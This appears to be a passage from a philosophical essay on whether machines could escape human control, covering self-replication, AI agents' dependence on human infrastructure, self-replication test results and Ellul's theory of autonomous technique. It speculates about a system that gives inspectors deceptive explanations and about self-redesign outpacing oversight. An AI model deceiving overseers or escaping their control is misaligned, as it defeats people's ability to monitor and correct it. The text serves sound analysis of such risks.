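The new machine, like the original, is (A + B + C) with the tape d(A + B + C). The method works because the machine both follows the tape as instructions and copies it as marks. If the constructor had to build the tape as well, the tape would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain a further description, and so on forever. Living cells solve the problem in much the same way, by reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it for their offspring.

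Von Neumann also showed how such machines could become more complicated. If the tape describes an extra device, D, as well as A, B and C, the offspring will have a D too. If an accident alters the part of the tape that describes D, the machine can still reproduce, and its descendants will inherit the change.

Von Neumann's machine can reproduce but can't look after itself. It finds all its parts ready-made, its design leaves out the supply of energy, and nothing would repair a broken unit. A mule, by contrast, feeds itself and heals but is normally sterile. Roden's earlier paper describes disconnection in terms of "functional and replicative independence", whereas his 2018 definition of a minimal agent mentions only self-maintenance, not copying. The later version is preferable, because a single machine that could repair itself indefinitely would pose much the same problem of control as a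 lineage of machines that wore out and replaced themselves.

### Five cases

Separating these capacities makes it easier to compare quite different systems. In the table, a system has its "own purposes" in a minimal sense if what it needs to keep going determines what counts as success or failure for it.

| Case | Energy | Repair | Copying | Own purposes | Dependence on humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
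| Bacterium | Draws it from its surroundings | Constantly rebuilds itself | Divides | Yes | None for most species |
| Virus | Uses the host cell's | None outside a cell | Only inside a cell | Doubtful | None, unless its hosts depend on us |
| Computer worm | Uses the host computer's | Cannot mend hardware | Spreads between computers | No, its author's | Complete |
| Corporation | Buys it | Replaces staff and equipment | Can found subsidiaries | Partly | Complete, since people are among its parts |
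| Present-day AI agent | Uses a data centre's | Can fix some software but not the hardware | Partial success in tests | No, people supply its goals | Complete for hardware and power |

The virus and the worm are alike in most columns. Both rely on a host for energy and for the machinery to copy themselves. They differ in the last column, because a virus that infects wild bacteria would carry on if humans died out, while a worm would stop when the computers did. A program can nevertheless escape its author's control with almost no functional autonomy. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread to thousands of computers on the early internet and slowed many of them badly, which he said he had not intended. It couldn't have lasted a day without power stations and computer owners.

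A corporation is more puzzling. It buys energy, replaces its staff and machines, defends itself in court, and moves into new markets when old ones decline. It also secures what it needs by being useful to customers, which is how step 4 describes the growth of functional autonomy. It may outlive its founders and pursue profit in ways that few of its employees would choose. It scores very highly on Roden's measure, but it is clearly part of the Wide Human because it would cease to exist immediately if its people did.

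The example of the corporation shows that functional autonomy combines power and independence, and that one can increase while the other decreases. A villager who moves to a city and becomes a surgeon can do far more with her surroundings, but she also relies on far more people. Roden's examples of arthritis and fitness concern power, but the first step of the argument about control concerns a system's independence, meaning that it can maintain itself without depending on any function it serves for humans. Evidence that machines are becoming more powerful is therefore not, by itself, evidence for that step.

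### Why language models fall short

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies turn such models into agents by adding stored memory, routines for planning and checking results, access to other software, and sometimes other models. Whether the result counts as an agent depends on one's theory of mind. On one long-standing view, thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, and a language model can qualify. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes such systems as agency without intelligence.

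Barandiaran and Almendros find this too generous, because not everything a system puts out is an action. Someone who reaches for a bicycle acts, while someone whom the wind blows into it doesn't. They adopt a definition with three conditions, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency:

- Individuality. The system produces or sustains itself and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
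- Normativity. Its own continued existence determines what is good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry. The system itself is the source of its dealings with the environment, and it regulates them by those norms.

Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane. Because it has to keep making them, sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are poisonous. It adjusts its own movement to reach more sugar. The third condition rules out cases where a system benefits from what others do. A nurse who turns a patient over in bed serves the patient's needs, but turning over isn't the patient's action.

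Language models fail the first condition, they argue, because people and their tools keep the models in existence. It is hard even to say what the individual would be. The text passing through the system comes and goes, the model is a fixed set of operations, and the hardware runs the same way whatever program is on it. Nothing the model writes makes the hardware last longer.

Models fail the second condition because nothing is at stake for them. Training adjusts them to reduce an error that engineers have defined, and a model doesn't break down when it answers badly. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros mention that models can often identify their own mistakes when asked but don't notice them otherwise. This evidence is weak, though their main argument doesn't rely on it. They acknowledge elsewhere that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models, and a model that caught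 its mistakes unprompted would be no closer to needing anything.

Models partly meet the third condition. A basic chatbot responds to a prompt and then stops, but an agent that writes its own plan, stores notes and acts on them later has more influence over what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to something rolling downhill, and they allow that an agent can reshape some of the slope as it goes. They still conclude that such an agent is an automaton, because it doesn't meet the first two conditions.

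Their conclusion agrees with Roden's measure, because a system that does nothing to sustain itself isn't a minimal agent in his sense either. It is also more durable than criticism based on test scores. They noted that agents still performed far worse than people on tests of practical tasks, but agents can improve at them without becoming any more self-sustaining. For the same reason, the conclusion offers limited reassurance, since Wiener's war-game machine could start a war without meeting either of the first two conditions.

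Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions could also apply to a larger system that includes the model. They accept that a network of habits, and not only a metabolism, can form a self-sustaining individual. A company that owns data centres, earns money from its models and spends it on chips and electricity sustains itself, and its models help it do so. At present it needs people in almost every role. If machines replaced them one by one, the company could in principle keep running without people, even if none of its models had become an agent on its own.

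### Evidence on copying

Researchers have tested copying in present-day AI more directly than the other capacities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that success rates on some component tasks of self-replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It ran these tests in controlled settings and cautioned that the results don't show a model could replicate itself in real conditions.

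A model's success rates on separate tasks can greatly overstate its chance of completing all of them. If self-replication required five tasks in sequence, and a model had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8 per cent of the time. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point about agents that work without people to correct them: someone could follow a recipe with 98 per cent accuracy and still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. But a model that could notice a failure and try again would do much better than 8 per cent. Real conditions also add obstacles that a test may leave out, such as an owner who notices an unfamiliar program and deletes it.

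Even a model that always succeeded in copying itself to another computer would still depend on people to build the computers. In von Neumann's terms, it would be using only the copier, duplicating its description and placing it in a machine that somebody else had built. The constructor is the worldwide industry that makes computers. A rise from 5 to 60 per cent is good evidence that models are getting better at something computer worms already do. That matters for anyone who wants to be sure of deleting every copy, but it is not evidence that models need people any less.

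### The dependence objection

The most natural objection to the idea that machines could become independent is that they need us for everything. A modern AI system runs on chips that only a few factories can make. These factories rely on very pure chemicals, equipment from specialized suppliers, and engineers who have learned some of what they know from experience and never written it down. A data centre needs steady electricity and cooling, which depend on power stations, transformers and the crews who repair them after storms. Technicians replace disks and fans as they wear out. Each supplier has suppliers of its own, and people work at every stage. To do without us, a system would have to take over a large part of an industrial economy as well as its own maintenance.

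Roden accepts that the AI of his time was dependent in this way, and nothing in the account of language models above suggests that this has changed. The objection is therefore right about current AI, but it counts against the first step of the reconstructed argument only if the dependence is permanent.

Functional autonomy can't require complete self-sufficiency, because every organism depends on others. Humans can't live without the plants that produce oxygen or the insects that pollinate crops, but no one concludes that we are not autonomous. This comparison doesn't answer the objection, though, because people, unlike plants and insects, can deliberately refuse to supply what a system needs, such as electricity.

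How much control this gives us is less clear, because the dependence is mutual. If a bank's payment system misbehaved, its owners could cut the power, but their customers would be unable to buy food. A system may also depend on people without depending on those responsible for it. A corporation needs staff, but it can replace any particular employee. Likewise, an AI system that earned money might pay strangers for electricity and repairs after its makers had refused to provide them. It would not be posthuman, since it would still rely on the Wide Human and contribute to it, but its makers would have lost the leverage that the objection assumes they have.

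The other reply is that machines can become less dependent on people. They already do many jobs in chip factories and power stations that people once did, and no law of nature prevents them from doing the rest. Bacteria show that a system can gather its own energy, replace its own parts and copy itself without any industry. The objection therefore applies mainly to the kind of machines we now build, and has little force against engineered organisms, which start with most of what they need.

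For those machines, history gives mixed evidence. Automation has reduced the number of people needed to make a given quantity of many goods. But as tools have become more capable, they have usually relied on more people in more places. A village smith could make a hammer from local iron and charcoal, while no single country makes an advanced chip entirely from its own materials and equipment. A more capable machine may therefore be less independent than the simpler one it replaced.

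Nor is the share of work that machines do a good measure, since one remaining dependence can matter more than all the others. Suppose people supply the desert plant with several items that it can't make. For each item, let s be the stock on site and r the amount the plant uses per year. If all deliveries stopped, the plant's remaining life in years would be

T = the smallest value of s/r among those items.

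With 40 spare control chips and 2 failures a year, the chips would last 20 years. With 6 barrels of lubricant and 2 used a year, the lubricant would last about 3 years, and the plant would then stop. Learning to make chips wouldn't keep it running any longer, but learning to make lubricant would give it 17 more years, until the chips ran out.

An inspector could test whether the plant had become less dependent by stopping every delivery, keeping the staff out, and recording how long it ran. If successive versions lasted three years, then ten, then thirty, that would show it had. The strongest evidence would be that the plant had begun to make whichever item used to run out first. The inspector would also need to check that the workshop could replace its own tools, since otherwise its stock of tools would become the next limit. The trial would have to last long enough to include unexpected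 faults, because a machine that can handle only anticipated failures still needs someone to deal with the others.

Longer unsupervised tasks or more copies on rented computers would not be evidence of this kind, because neither changes which supplies run out. The trial is easiest to carry out on something like the desert plant, where deliveries can be stopped at the gate. For a system spread over data centres in many countries, nobody could stop all the deliveries without also shutting down much that people rely on. An inspector would have to work from records of who supplies and repairs what, and those records might omit an essential item.

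## Whether posthuman agents would be intelligible

Once an inspector had shown that the desert plant could run without deliveries, she would want to know what it was going to do. If people ran the plant, she could ask them. They would explain their plans by what they believed and wanted, and she could object if their reasons were bad. Philosophers disagree about whether she could do this with every possible posthuman. Bounded posthumanists hold that every posthuman agent would have to share certain conditions of human agency, so we already know something about posthumans. Unbounded posthumanists hold that nobody can know in advance that posthumans would have to share any such conditions.

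The second step of the argument about control was that nothing guarantees that posthumans would share our kind of agency or our values. A strong enough version of the bounded view would refute the claim about agency but not the claim about values, because people who reason well together can still want incompatible things.

### The argument for bounded posthumanism

Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, reconstructs the bounded view in order to attack it. In slightly simplified form, the argument is:

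1. Certain conditions on thought and action hold for all agents.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these conditions hold for all agents.
3. Human agents know that they are agents.
4. Human agents can therefore correctly infer that all agents satisfy the conditions.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.

It follows that human agents can correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy the conditions too.

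Step 3 is hard to deny, step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, and Roden accepts step 5 because he stipulates that only agents can disconnect. The dispute is therefore about steps 1 and 2. Step 2 is more ambitious, because a condition could hold for all agents even if no agent could discover it by reflecting on its own agency. For example, all agents use energy, but people learned this by studying heat and living bodies, not by reflecting on their agency.

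How interesting the argument is also depends on which conditions it sets for all agents. Roden too once accepted such a condition, since his minimal agent has to maintain itself. If that were the only condition, the inspector could not use the bounded view to judge whether the plant could explain itself.

Daryl Wennemann's *Posthuman Personhood* proposes a much richer condition. According to Roden, Wennemann adopts the Kantian idea that agents are persons, who can justify their actions by reasons and by norms they share with a community. Posthuman agents would then be social beings and probably language users, however strange their bodies or habits. A robot with forty arms could be an agent, but only if it could discuss whether its actions were justified.

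### Why thought might require language

Donald Davidson offered an argument that supports this condition. In his essay "Thought and Talk", he tried to show that only creatures with a language have beliefs:

1. To believe something is to hold it true.
2. Anyone who holds something true must understand that she could be mistaken.
3. To understand this, she needs the concept of a belief.
4. She can't have this concept without using it, which means attributing true and false beliefs to others.
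5. To attribute beliefs to others, she needs a language in common with them.

Davidson's example is a dog that seems to know that its master, Mr Smith, is home. Mr Smith is also the president of a bank. Does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? We can't ask the dog, because it can't talk, and Davidson thought that we have no real idea how else to settle such a question.

The second step is the weak point. A dog that digs for a bone, finds nothing and tries another spot has corrected an error, and it could do so without any thoughts about errors. Davidson could reply that the dog doesn't really have beliefs and only behaves as if it did. But that reply uses "belief" in a demanding sense, and the dog shows that a creature can act quite effectively without beliefs in that sense.

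Robert Brandom tries to explain how real belief differs from apparent belief. He starts from Daniel Dennett's proposal that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing them to it. By this standard, frogs that catch flies and robots that run mazes have beliefs. Brandom replies that the frog has beliefs only from the point of view of whoever interprets it. He argues that some creatures must have thoughts in their own right, because if every interpreter's thoughts depended on a further interpreter, nobody's thoughts would ever get their content.

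For Brandom, these are creatures that take part in the "game of giving and asking for reasons". Someone who says that a tile is red commits herself to its being coloured, and other people can hold her to that. A parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things makes no such commitment. Understanding a speaker means keeping track of what she has committed herself to and what she has a right to conclude. For example, a speaker who knows that Mr Smith is home, but not that he is the president of the bank, can't conclude that the president of the bank is home.

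Reza Negarestani extends this line of thought to artificial minds in his book *Intelligence and Spirit*. Moynihan (2019) explains in a sympathetic review, *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, that the book follows an imaginary infant AI named Kanzi, after a bonobo that learned artificial languages. Kanzi acquires one capacity after another and becomes a full thinker only when it can use language and answer for its judgements. Negarestani holds that reason doesn't depend on our biology and that its standards bind any mind, "biotic or post-biotic" in Moynihan's phrase. He therefore rejects the idea of an intelligence that nobody could understand. He also denies that a mind could consist only in surviving or maximising reward.

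These philosophers all use demanding notions of thought or agency, which creates a problem for the five-step argument. Roden accepts step 5 because posthumans would be agents in the minimal sense, which even bacteria satisfy. But step 1, with Brandom's or Wennemann's conditions, is plausible only for agents that reason. If "agent" has the minimal sense throughout, step 1 is false. If it has the demanding sense throughout, nobody has shown that posthumans would have to be agents. Either way, the argument does not limit what could leave the Wide Human. A machine that collected copper and defended its stores could be very hard to stop even if it had no mind by Negarestani's standard.

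This criticism leaves open the narrower claim that any posthuman that really thought could give reasons, even if other posthumans couldn't. Roden challenges this claim too.

### The regress of interpreters

Brandom's account depends on norms, so he has to say what makes it the case that a community follows one norm and not another. Its past behaviour isn't enough. Roden uses an example from Saul Kripke in which someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule called "quus":

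x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The two rules give the same answer for every sum she has done, but for 60 and 3 one gives 63 and the other gives 5. Infinitely many other rules also fit her past answers. One might try to identify her rule by how she would answer sums she hasn't yet done. Brandom objects that people make mistakes, so what someone would answer may differ from what her rule requires.

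Brandom's own solution is that norms exist because creatures treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. In a simple case, a ticket-taker gives tickets their authority by letting in the people who have them. Brandom needs such cases to work without language, because he accepts that speaking animals evolved from animals that couldn't speak.

Critics including Dennett and Anandi Hattiangadi reply that Kripke's problem recurs. When the ticket-taker opens the door, his behaviour fits the rule "admit anyone with a ticket", but it also fits "admit ticket-holders born within five miles", and even "admit nobody", if he is making a mistake. His thoughts about what tickets permit could determine which rule he is following, but Brandom was trying to explain how such thoughts are possible.

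The remaining option is that the rule is whichever one a competent interpreter would attribute to him. Roden argues that the theory then explains thought by relying on an interpreter whose own capacity for thought it doesn't explain. Without an account of who could be an interpreter, we can't use the theory to determine what kinds of thinker are possible.

Brandom's defenders can respond in two ways. One comes from John Heil and C. B. Martin, who treat a disposition as a real property that something can block. On this view, a tired person could still be disposed to add even when she gives the wrong answer. Roden mentions this proposal but doesn't refute it. If it works, facts about a person could determine which rule she follows, and the theory would need no interpreter.

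Negarestani responds that looking for physical facts that determine what a rule requires is a category mistake. Statements about what people ought to conclude serve a different purpose from statements about what happens, and scientists rely on standards of evidence whenever they describe the world. He is right that science needs norms, but this doesn't explain how animals that followed no norms had descendants that did.

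The regress doesn't show that Brandom is wrong, and Roden says that theories of this kind are unilluminating rather than false. Every thinker might turn out to need a language, just as every living thing might turn out to need water. But this is a hypothesis to investigate, and bounded posthumanists claim to know the answer in advance.

In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden also gives an example of intelligent action that doesn't seem to follow rules. He is responding to Ray Brassier, who holds that to be free is to act on rules that one can state and revise. The jazz pianist Herbie Hancock once felt certain that he had played a wrong note in a performance with Miles Davis, until Davis's response made it sound right. Roden argues that Hancock couldn't already have accepted a rule that allowed the note, because it had sounded wrong to him, and that he couldn't have learned one from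 a single surprising response. The example is good evidence that some skilled action goes beyond rules, but weak evidence about agents without language, since both musicians had language.

### Dark phenomena

Phenomenologists look for the conditions of agency in the structure of experience. Edmund Husserl held that we experience a table as a single object because we are aware of it as the same thing while our views of it change. This takes an awareness of time, so he concluded that experiencing any object requires it. If he was right, posthumans that experienced objects would experience time in at least some of the ways we do.

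Roden replies that parts of our experience are "dark", meaning that having them gives us little or no understanding of what they are like. *Nature's Dark Domain* draws on experiments about perception. People can distinguish very similar tones or colours when they perceive them together but can't reliably identify the same ones when they come one after another. Even trained musicians often overlook mistunings about as large as the smallest difference in pitch that listeners can detect. People can distinguish about ten million colours but have only around thirty names for them. When George Sperling showed people twelve letters and numbers for a twentieth of a second, they reported seeing all or nearly all of them but could identify only about four.

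Some psychologists and philosophers think that people in such experiments overestimate how much they see. If they are right, people are wrong about their own experience, which would also support Roden's argument.

His main example is felt time. Time seems to flow continuously, but our attention and memory can't examine the experience at the finer and finer scales needed to tell whether it really is continuous. A film also looks continuous, although it consists of still pictures. Roden (2014) concludes in *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena* that if the deep structure of felt time is dark, scientific evidence could overturn philosophers' claims about what agency requires.

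The evidence about tones and colours mostly concerns fine detail, and people can know something's general structure without knowing its details. Someone who can't name ten million colours still knows that orange is between red and yellow. A phenomenologist could therefore give up the claim that felt time is continuous but still hold that every agent must distinguish earlier from later. Roden's argument is much less effective against this more modest claim.

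The argument also doesn't directly affect Davidson or Brandom, who start from what belief and assertion require, not from introspection. Roden extends it to them by saying that our practices of interpretation are dark too, because we understand one another without knowing how we do it. This is a reason to be cautious about saying what other minds must be like. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads the argument as showing that there are no fundamental reasons why posthumans would have to share our world, but it shows only that examining our own experience may not be enough to discover such reasons.

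### The hyperplastic agent

Roden's third reply describes an agent that we couldn't understand in terms of beliefs and desires. *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* calls an agent "hyperplastic" if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself and still be hyperplastic afterwards. A person might need hours of therapy to get rid of unpleasant memories of milk, whereas a hyperplastic agent would find the connections responsible and change them.

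His argument, with its assumptions written out, is roughly this:

1. Hyperplastic agents are possible.
2. Every belief or desire is also a physical state, so a hyperplastic agent can change any of its beliefs or desires by changing its structure.
3. No strict laws connect physical states with beliefs and desires.
4. Rough generalizations about those connections are reliable only while an agent's basic design stays fairly constant, and a hyperplastic agent's design doesn't.
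5. A hyperplastic agent therefore can't predict what it will believe or want after changing itself.
6. To plan its changes, it needs descriptions of itself that let it predict their results.
7. It would therefore have to plan in terms other than beliefs and desires, and neither humans nor other hyperplastic agents could use those terms to predict what it would do.

Steps 2 and 3 come from Davidson's theory of mind, "anomalous monism". Davidson held that every mental event is a physical event but that no strict laws link mental descriptions to physical ones. When we attribute beliefs to someone, we try to make sense of her as a whole and to find her reasonable, which we don't have to do when we describe her physically. We may revise any attribution as we learn more. If a man puts salt in his tea, we might conclude that he likes salty tea or that he mistook the salt for sugar, depending on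 what else he says and does.

Someone who rejects Davidson's theory can reject the argument. Reductionists hold that psychology reduces to a more basic science. They usually think that thoughts are as real as the brain states they reduce to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*. If the reduction also supplied laws linking thoughts to brain states, a hyperplastic agent with a complete science of its own brain could work out which beliefs a change to its brain would produce. Roden concedes that some forms of reduction may survive Davidson's arguments, and assumes for his argument that Davidson is right.

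Even if Davidson is right, the lack of strict laws doesn't prevent useful prediction. Doctors have no exceptionless law about anaesthetics, but they can reliably predict that a patient will fall asleep. The argument therefore depends on step 4, which has a serious weakness. A hyperplastic agent can change its design at any time but doesn't have to. If it left most of its structure alone for ten years to finish a long project, it could use ordinary psychology throughout. Roden objects that it could never rule out losing a belief through one of its own changes. But it makes those changes itself, so it would normally know whether it was about to make one, and it could try the change on a copy of itself first.

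The milk example reveals another difficulty. To remove the memories, the agent has to know which connections produce them and what changing those connections will do. According to step 5, it can't have this kind of knowledge. Roden could reply that the agent would be taking a risk, because the same change might also delete its belief that Lima is the capital of Peru. But the agent would still be making a prediction, even if a risky one, as brain surgeons do.

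Hyperplastic agents may also be physically impossible. Matter consists of particles, so there is presumably a limit to how fine a change can be. Whatever carries out each change must also keep working while it does so. In 2018, Roden acknowledged that significant hyperplasticity might not be possible in worlds like ours. He treated it as an ideal limit whose role is "salutary not demonstrative", meaning that it is supposed to make us doubt that our ideas of agency apply everywhere, not to prove that they don't.

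The argument is more convincing as a claim about degrees of hyperplasticity, which could matter even if no real machine were fully hyperplastic. We can predict people from their beliefs and desires partly because people change slowly. A machine that redesigned itself every decade might be as easy to predict between redesigns as a person is, while one that redesigned itself every hour might be impossible to predict in this way.

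### Agents nobody could recognize

One objection is that we have no reason to call a hyperplastic being an agent if nobody could understand its actions. Roden presents this objection in a short dialogue between Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla holds that there could be agents we can't recognize. Charybdis finds this absurd because she doesn't see how a concept could cover things nobody could apply it to.

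One way to defend Charybdis is to deny that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, a view taken in the LessWrong forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. On this view, calling something an agent partly describes how an observer can usefully think about it. If no observer could usefully think of a system as an agent, the word would have no meaning when applied to it.

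Roden replies that Charybdis leaves us with the claim that agents are whatever we call agents. Human habits of speech are a poor guide to a future that might not include humans. He adds that hyperplastic agents might be intelligible to something, even if language users couldn't interpret them. For example, they might recognize one another by methods we lack.

We could recognize a posthuman as a minimal agent without being able to interpret it. Nobody can reason with a bacterium, but a biologist can see that it feeds and repairs itself. Likewise, the inspector could watch the desert plant replace its panels even if it never answered a question. Charybdis's objection therefore fails against posthumans of this kind, but it succeeds against a being that didn't maintain itself in any way we could identify. We would have no reason to call such a being an agent rather than an unusual natural process,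 like weather, although it might be just as dangerous.

Roden nevertheless takes the second possibility seriously, so he conceded in 2018 that, without a general account of agents, his thesis has no criteria for telling when one has disconnected. He distinguishes two versions of unbounded posthumanism. In the first, agents are self-maintaining systems. In the second, the concept of an agent is completely indeterminate, and only actual disconnections could give "disconnection" any content. Roden tentatively compares this to how a hashtag works, but the comparison doesn't explain how anyone would recognize a disconnection, since disconnections don't carry a visible label as hashtagged posts do.

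The first version is more useful, even though its test might miss some very strange posthumans.

### Stated reasons and measured behaviour

If Wennemann is right about posthumans, an inspector could ask the desert plant why it was storing so much copper, and challenge the answer if it conflicted with something it had told her earlier. She would still need to weigh the copper, because a being that can give reasons can also lie, and Davidson's and Brandom's arguments don't show that it would be honest.

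If the unbounded view is right, the plant might produce fluent explanations without having any beliefs to express. Perhaps it generates whatever reports have made inspectors leave in the past. An overseer who relied on those reports wouldn't learn why the plant was storing copper. Measuring its stores and power use would serve her better, because she wouldn't need to know whether the plant had reasons at all.

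An overseer would still have to decide how far her measurements applied to new situations. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* raises this question about AI systems, asking what in their mechanics would let predictions based on goals hold in unfamiliar conditions. A system's stated reasons might match its behaviour in every test because they influence what it does, or only because the tests are similar. To tell which, the overseer would need tests that differ in relevant ways, or some knowledge of how the system works inside.

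A system that kept redesigning itself would cause trouble for both overseers. Suppose the inspector needs thirty days of observation to learn how the plant responds when someone cuts a circuit, and the plant redesigns its controls every ten days. By the time she had enough data, most of it would describe controls that no longer existed. The plant's explanations would be out of date for the same reason. She would do better to monitor the redesigns, or to limit how often they happened, while she still had access to the controls.

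## Whether technical change drives itself

An overseer who limits how often a machine redesigns itself controls that machine, but she may have had no say in whether anyone built such machines. The third step of the argument about control is that nobody has that say, because nobody steers the technical change that might produce a posthuman. Whether this is true depends on how technologies come about and what makes them spread.

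### Instrumentalism and substantivism

Instrumentalists hold that technology is a neutral means to ends that people choose. On this view, according to Roden's *In and Out of Control*, only the ends can be evaluated. An instrumentalist would blame a stabbing on the attacker and consider the knife neither good nor bad. Substantivists hold that technology has a character or dynamic of its own that shapes the ends people pursue. According to Vaccari's *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics* (2020), their two founding theses are that technology develops by its own laws, beyond human control, and that machines embody values their users may never have chosen.

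A technology can favour one way of living over another without being beyond human control. If a town council deliberately rebuilds its centre for cars and the shops move out to the ring road, a resident who would rather walk now has to drive, but the council planned all of this. Only the claim about control bears directly on the third step.

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave substantivism its most abstract form. He thought modern technology was essentially a way in which things appear to us, as stock to order and use. His example was a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, which makes the river appear as a supplier of water power. In his view, people didn't choose this outlook, so wiser owners or better machines wouldn't remove it. It is hard to say what evidence could count against this claim. Ellul's version is easier to test because he explained modern technique by ordinary causes,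 such as population growth and the weakening of guilds and churches. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, points out that Ellul saw the rise of modern technique as a coincidence, whereas Heidegger saw it as the outcome of a destiny thousands of years old.

### Ellul's features of modern technique

Ellul thought that earlier societies had techniques but kept them within narrow limits. They had few tools for any purpose, seldom tried to improve them, and rarely learned of methods from elsewhere. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of the book *Technique and Control*, describes the modern procedure that he contrasted with this. A technician lists the available means to a goal, estimates what each would cost and how likely it is to work, and recommends the most efficient. Ellul argued that this procedure had spread into every field, and that modern technique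 had five important features as a result:

- Automatism. Once measurement shows which method is most efficient, nobody has a real decision left to make. If one way of welding is cheaper and stronger than another, the engineer adopts it. Heystee compares this with working out that 4 is greater than 3.
- Self-augmentation. Each technique creates problems and opportunities that lead to further techniques. Heystee applies this to AI: earlier techniques produced more data than people could process, so engineers wrote software to recognize images and language.
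- Monism. Techniques form a connected whole, so nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. Ellul's example was nuclear research, which he thought had to pass through the atomic bomb before it could supply industry with power.
- Universalism. The same techniques spread to every country and every kind of activity. Ports all over the world use matching ships, cranes and containers, since a port with its own size of container would lose trade.
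- Autonomy. Politics, economics and morality don't determine which techniques people adopt. Ellul's clearest example, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, was automation. He claimed that industry and the armed forces took it up because it had become possible, and that their economic and political reasons came afterwards.

Ellul often wrote as if technique were a person with demands. Heystee warns readers not to take this literally, because technique exists only in what people and machines do. Ellul accepted that people govern individual techniques, for instance when they operate machines or build roads, but he denied that they govern technique as a whole.

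Even with these qualifications, some of the features are doubtful. Automatism is true partly by definition, because Ellul held that work is not technical to the extent that it involves meaningful choice. If an engineer picks a more expensive welding method because it is safer for the welders, Ellul can say that her decision wasn't technical. We therefore can't learn anything about the world from his claim until we know how many decisions are technical in his sense.

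The nuclear example doesn't support monism very well either. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded. The two were connected because a government at war funded the reactor as part of its bomb programme. Since then, Japan and several other countries have generated nuclear power without building a bomb. According to the magazine Plough, the philosopher Albert Borgmann thought Ellul saw technology too monolithically, and the history of nuclear power supports his view.

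Technical possibility alone does not explain automation, because many factories that could automate do not. Owners who pay low wages often keep methods that owners elsewhere have abandoned, as one would expect if costs influenced the decision from the start.

Self-augmentation is the most plausible of the five features. It doesn't require a single measure of efficiency or a seamless whole, and it is the one Roden keeps.

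Heystee draws a bolder conclusion from Ellul. He argues that people who fear AI might get out of control have overlooked that technology is already out of control, because society now pursues efficiency rather than human ends. But he means that people no longer steer technology, whereas those he criticizes, such as Nick Bostrom, mainly fear a loss of oversight. Even if Heystee's argument is sound, it would not remove the reason to fear machines that nobody can stop.

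### Winner on means and ends

Langdon Winner gave a more careful account of how technology can shape people's ends. He argued that people in large technical systems may adjust their ends to fit the means they have, which he called "reverse adaptation". People in these systems seldom select a tool for an end, use it and judge the result by that end, as is usually assumed, because most of them take part at only one point. A customer enjoys the product but has no say in the system's goals, and an employee keeps one component running.

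The wish to get about, for example, becomes the wish to own a car. A car owner then has reason to support roads, fuel supplies and garages, whether or not she ever had an opinion about them. Winner's more elaborate example was the machine-scored examination that American pupils took to enter college. In outline, the process goes like this:

1. Colleges want well-educated students and need a way to compare applicants.
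2. A multiple-choice test is cheap to score, but it can't measure how well someone writes.
3. Admission depends on the scores, so teachers and pupils concentrate on what the test measures.
4. Pupils write less, and their writing gets worse.

No one ever decided that writing was unimportant. An official of the testing organization said teachers were warning that schools wouldn't value writing unless the test required it.

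Winner identified two ways such changes spread. People who spend their working lives being fast and precise may come to value speed and precision everywhere, as when someone takes a speed-reading course and applies it to poetry. Institutions may also set up their decisions so that only questions about means can influence them. A school board that meets to discuss how to raise scores, for example, will probably not discuss what scores are for.

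This is a real problem for instrumentalists, who think people bring ends to technology from outside. But people may still be able to reverse the change. The College Board, which runs the best-known of these tests, added a compulsory essay in 2005 and made it optional in 2016. Identifiable people made both decisions, and each changed what teachers had reason to teach. Winner himself thought that people still steer technological society, but that their relation to it has become much less simple than we suppose.

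### Roden's new substantivism

Roden (2014) called the seventh chapter of *Posthuman Life* "New Substantivism". Roden's *In and Out of Control* divides Ellul's theory into the claim that the essence of technique is efficiency and an account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. He rejects the claim about essence and keeps a modified version of the account of autonomy.

There is good reason to doubt that efficiency could be the essence of anything, because it is a ratio of output to input and so depends on which inputs one counts. Suppose two farms have 100 hectares each. One employs 2 people and grows 600 tonnes of wheat, and the other employs 10 people and grows 800 tonnes. The first farm produces more per worker (300 tonnes against 80), but the second produces more per hectare (8 tonnes against 6). Which farm is more efficient depends on whether land or labour is scarcer,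 and the farming techniques themselves don't determine that.

Roden also argues that Ellul's two accounts are incompatible, because the account of autonomy requires that people can repeat techniques in different contexts of use. Techniques multiply because people carry them from one task to another. But if a technique were defined by its efficiency at some task, a method of pressing grapes, for example, would be a different technique, or none at all, when a printer used it to press paper onto type.

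To explain this, Roden borrows the idea of "iterability" from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. A written mark is iterable because it can work again without its author and in situations the author never imagined. A stranger can read a shopping list she finds in the street, and an artist can frame and sell it. Derrida held that a mark must be open to such reuse to have any meaning, since a mark that could work only once wouldn't be a word. He concluded that no fixed set of rules determines how people may use a symbol.

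Techniques are similarly repeatable, but only through some mechanism. An apprentice may need years beside a master, a printed manual can reach anyone who can read, and a computer can copy a program in seconds. Roden adds that particular mechanisms of repetition support particular cultural forms, which can be fragile. Jazz musicians, for instance, learn by replaying a recorded solo dozens of times, and they could not learn this way without recordings.

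With these ideas in place, the theory can be set out as an argument:

1. No technique has a single purpose built into it.
2. People can repeat a technique in settings other than the one where it began.
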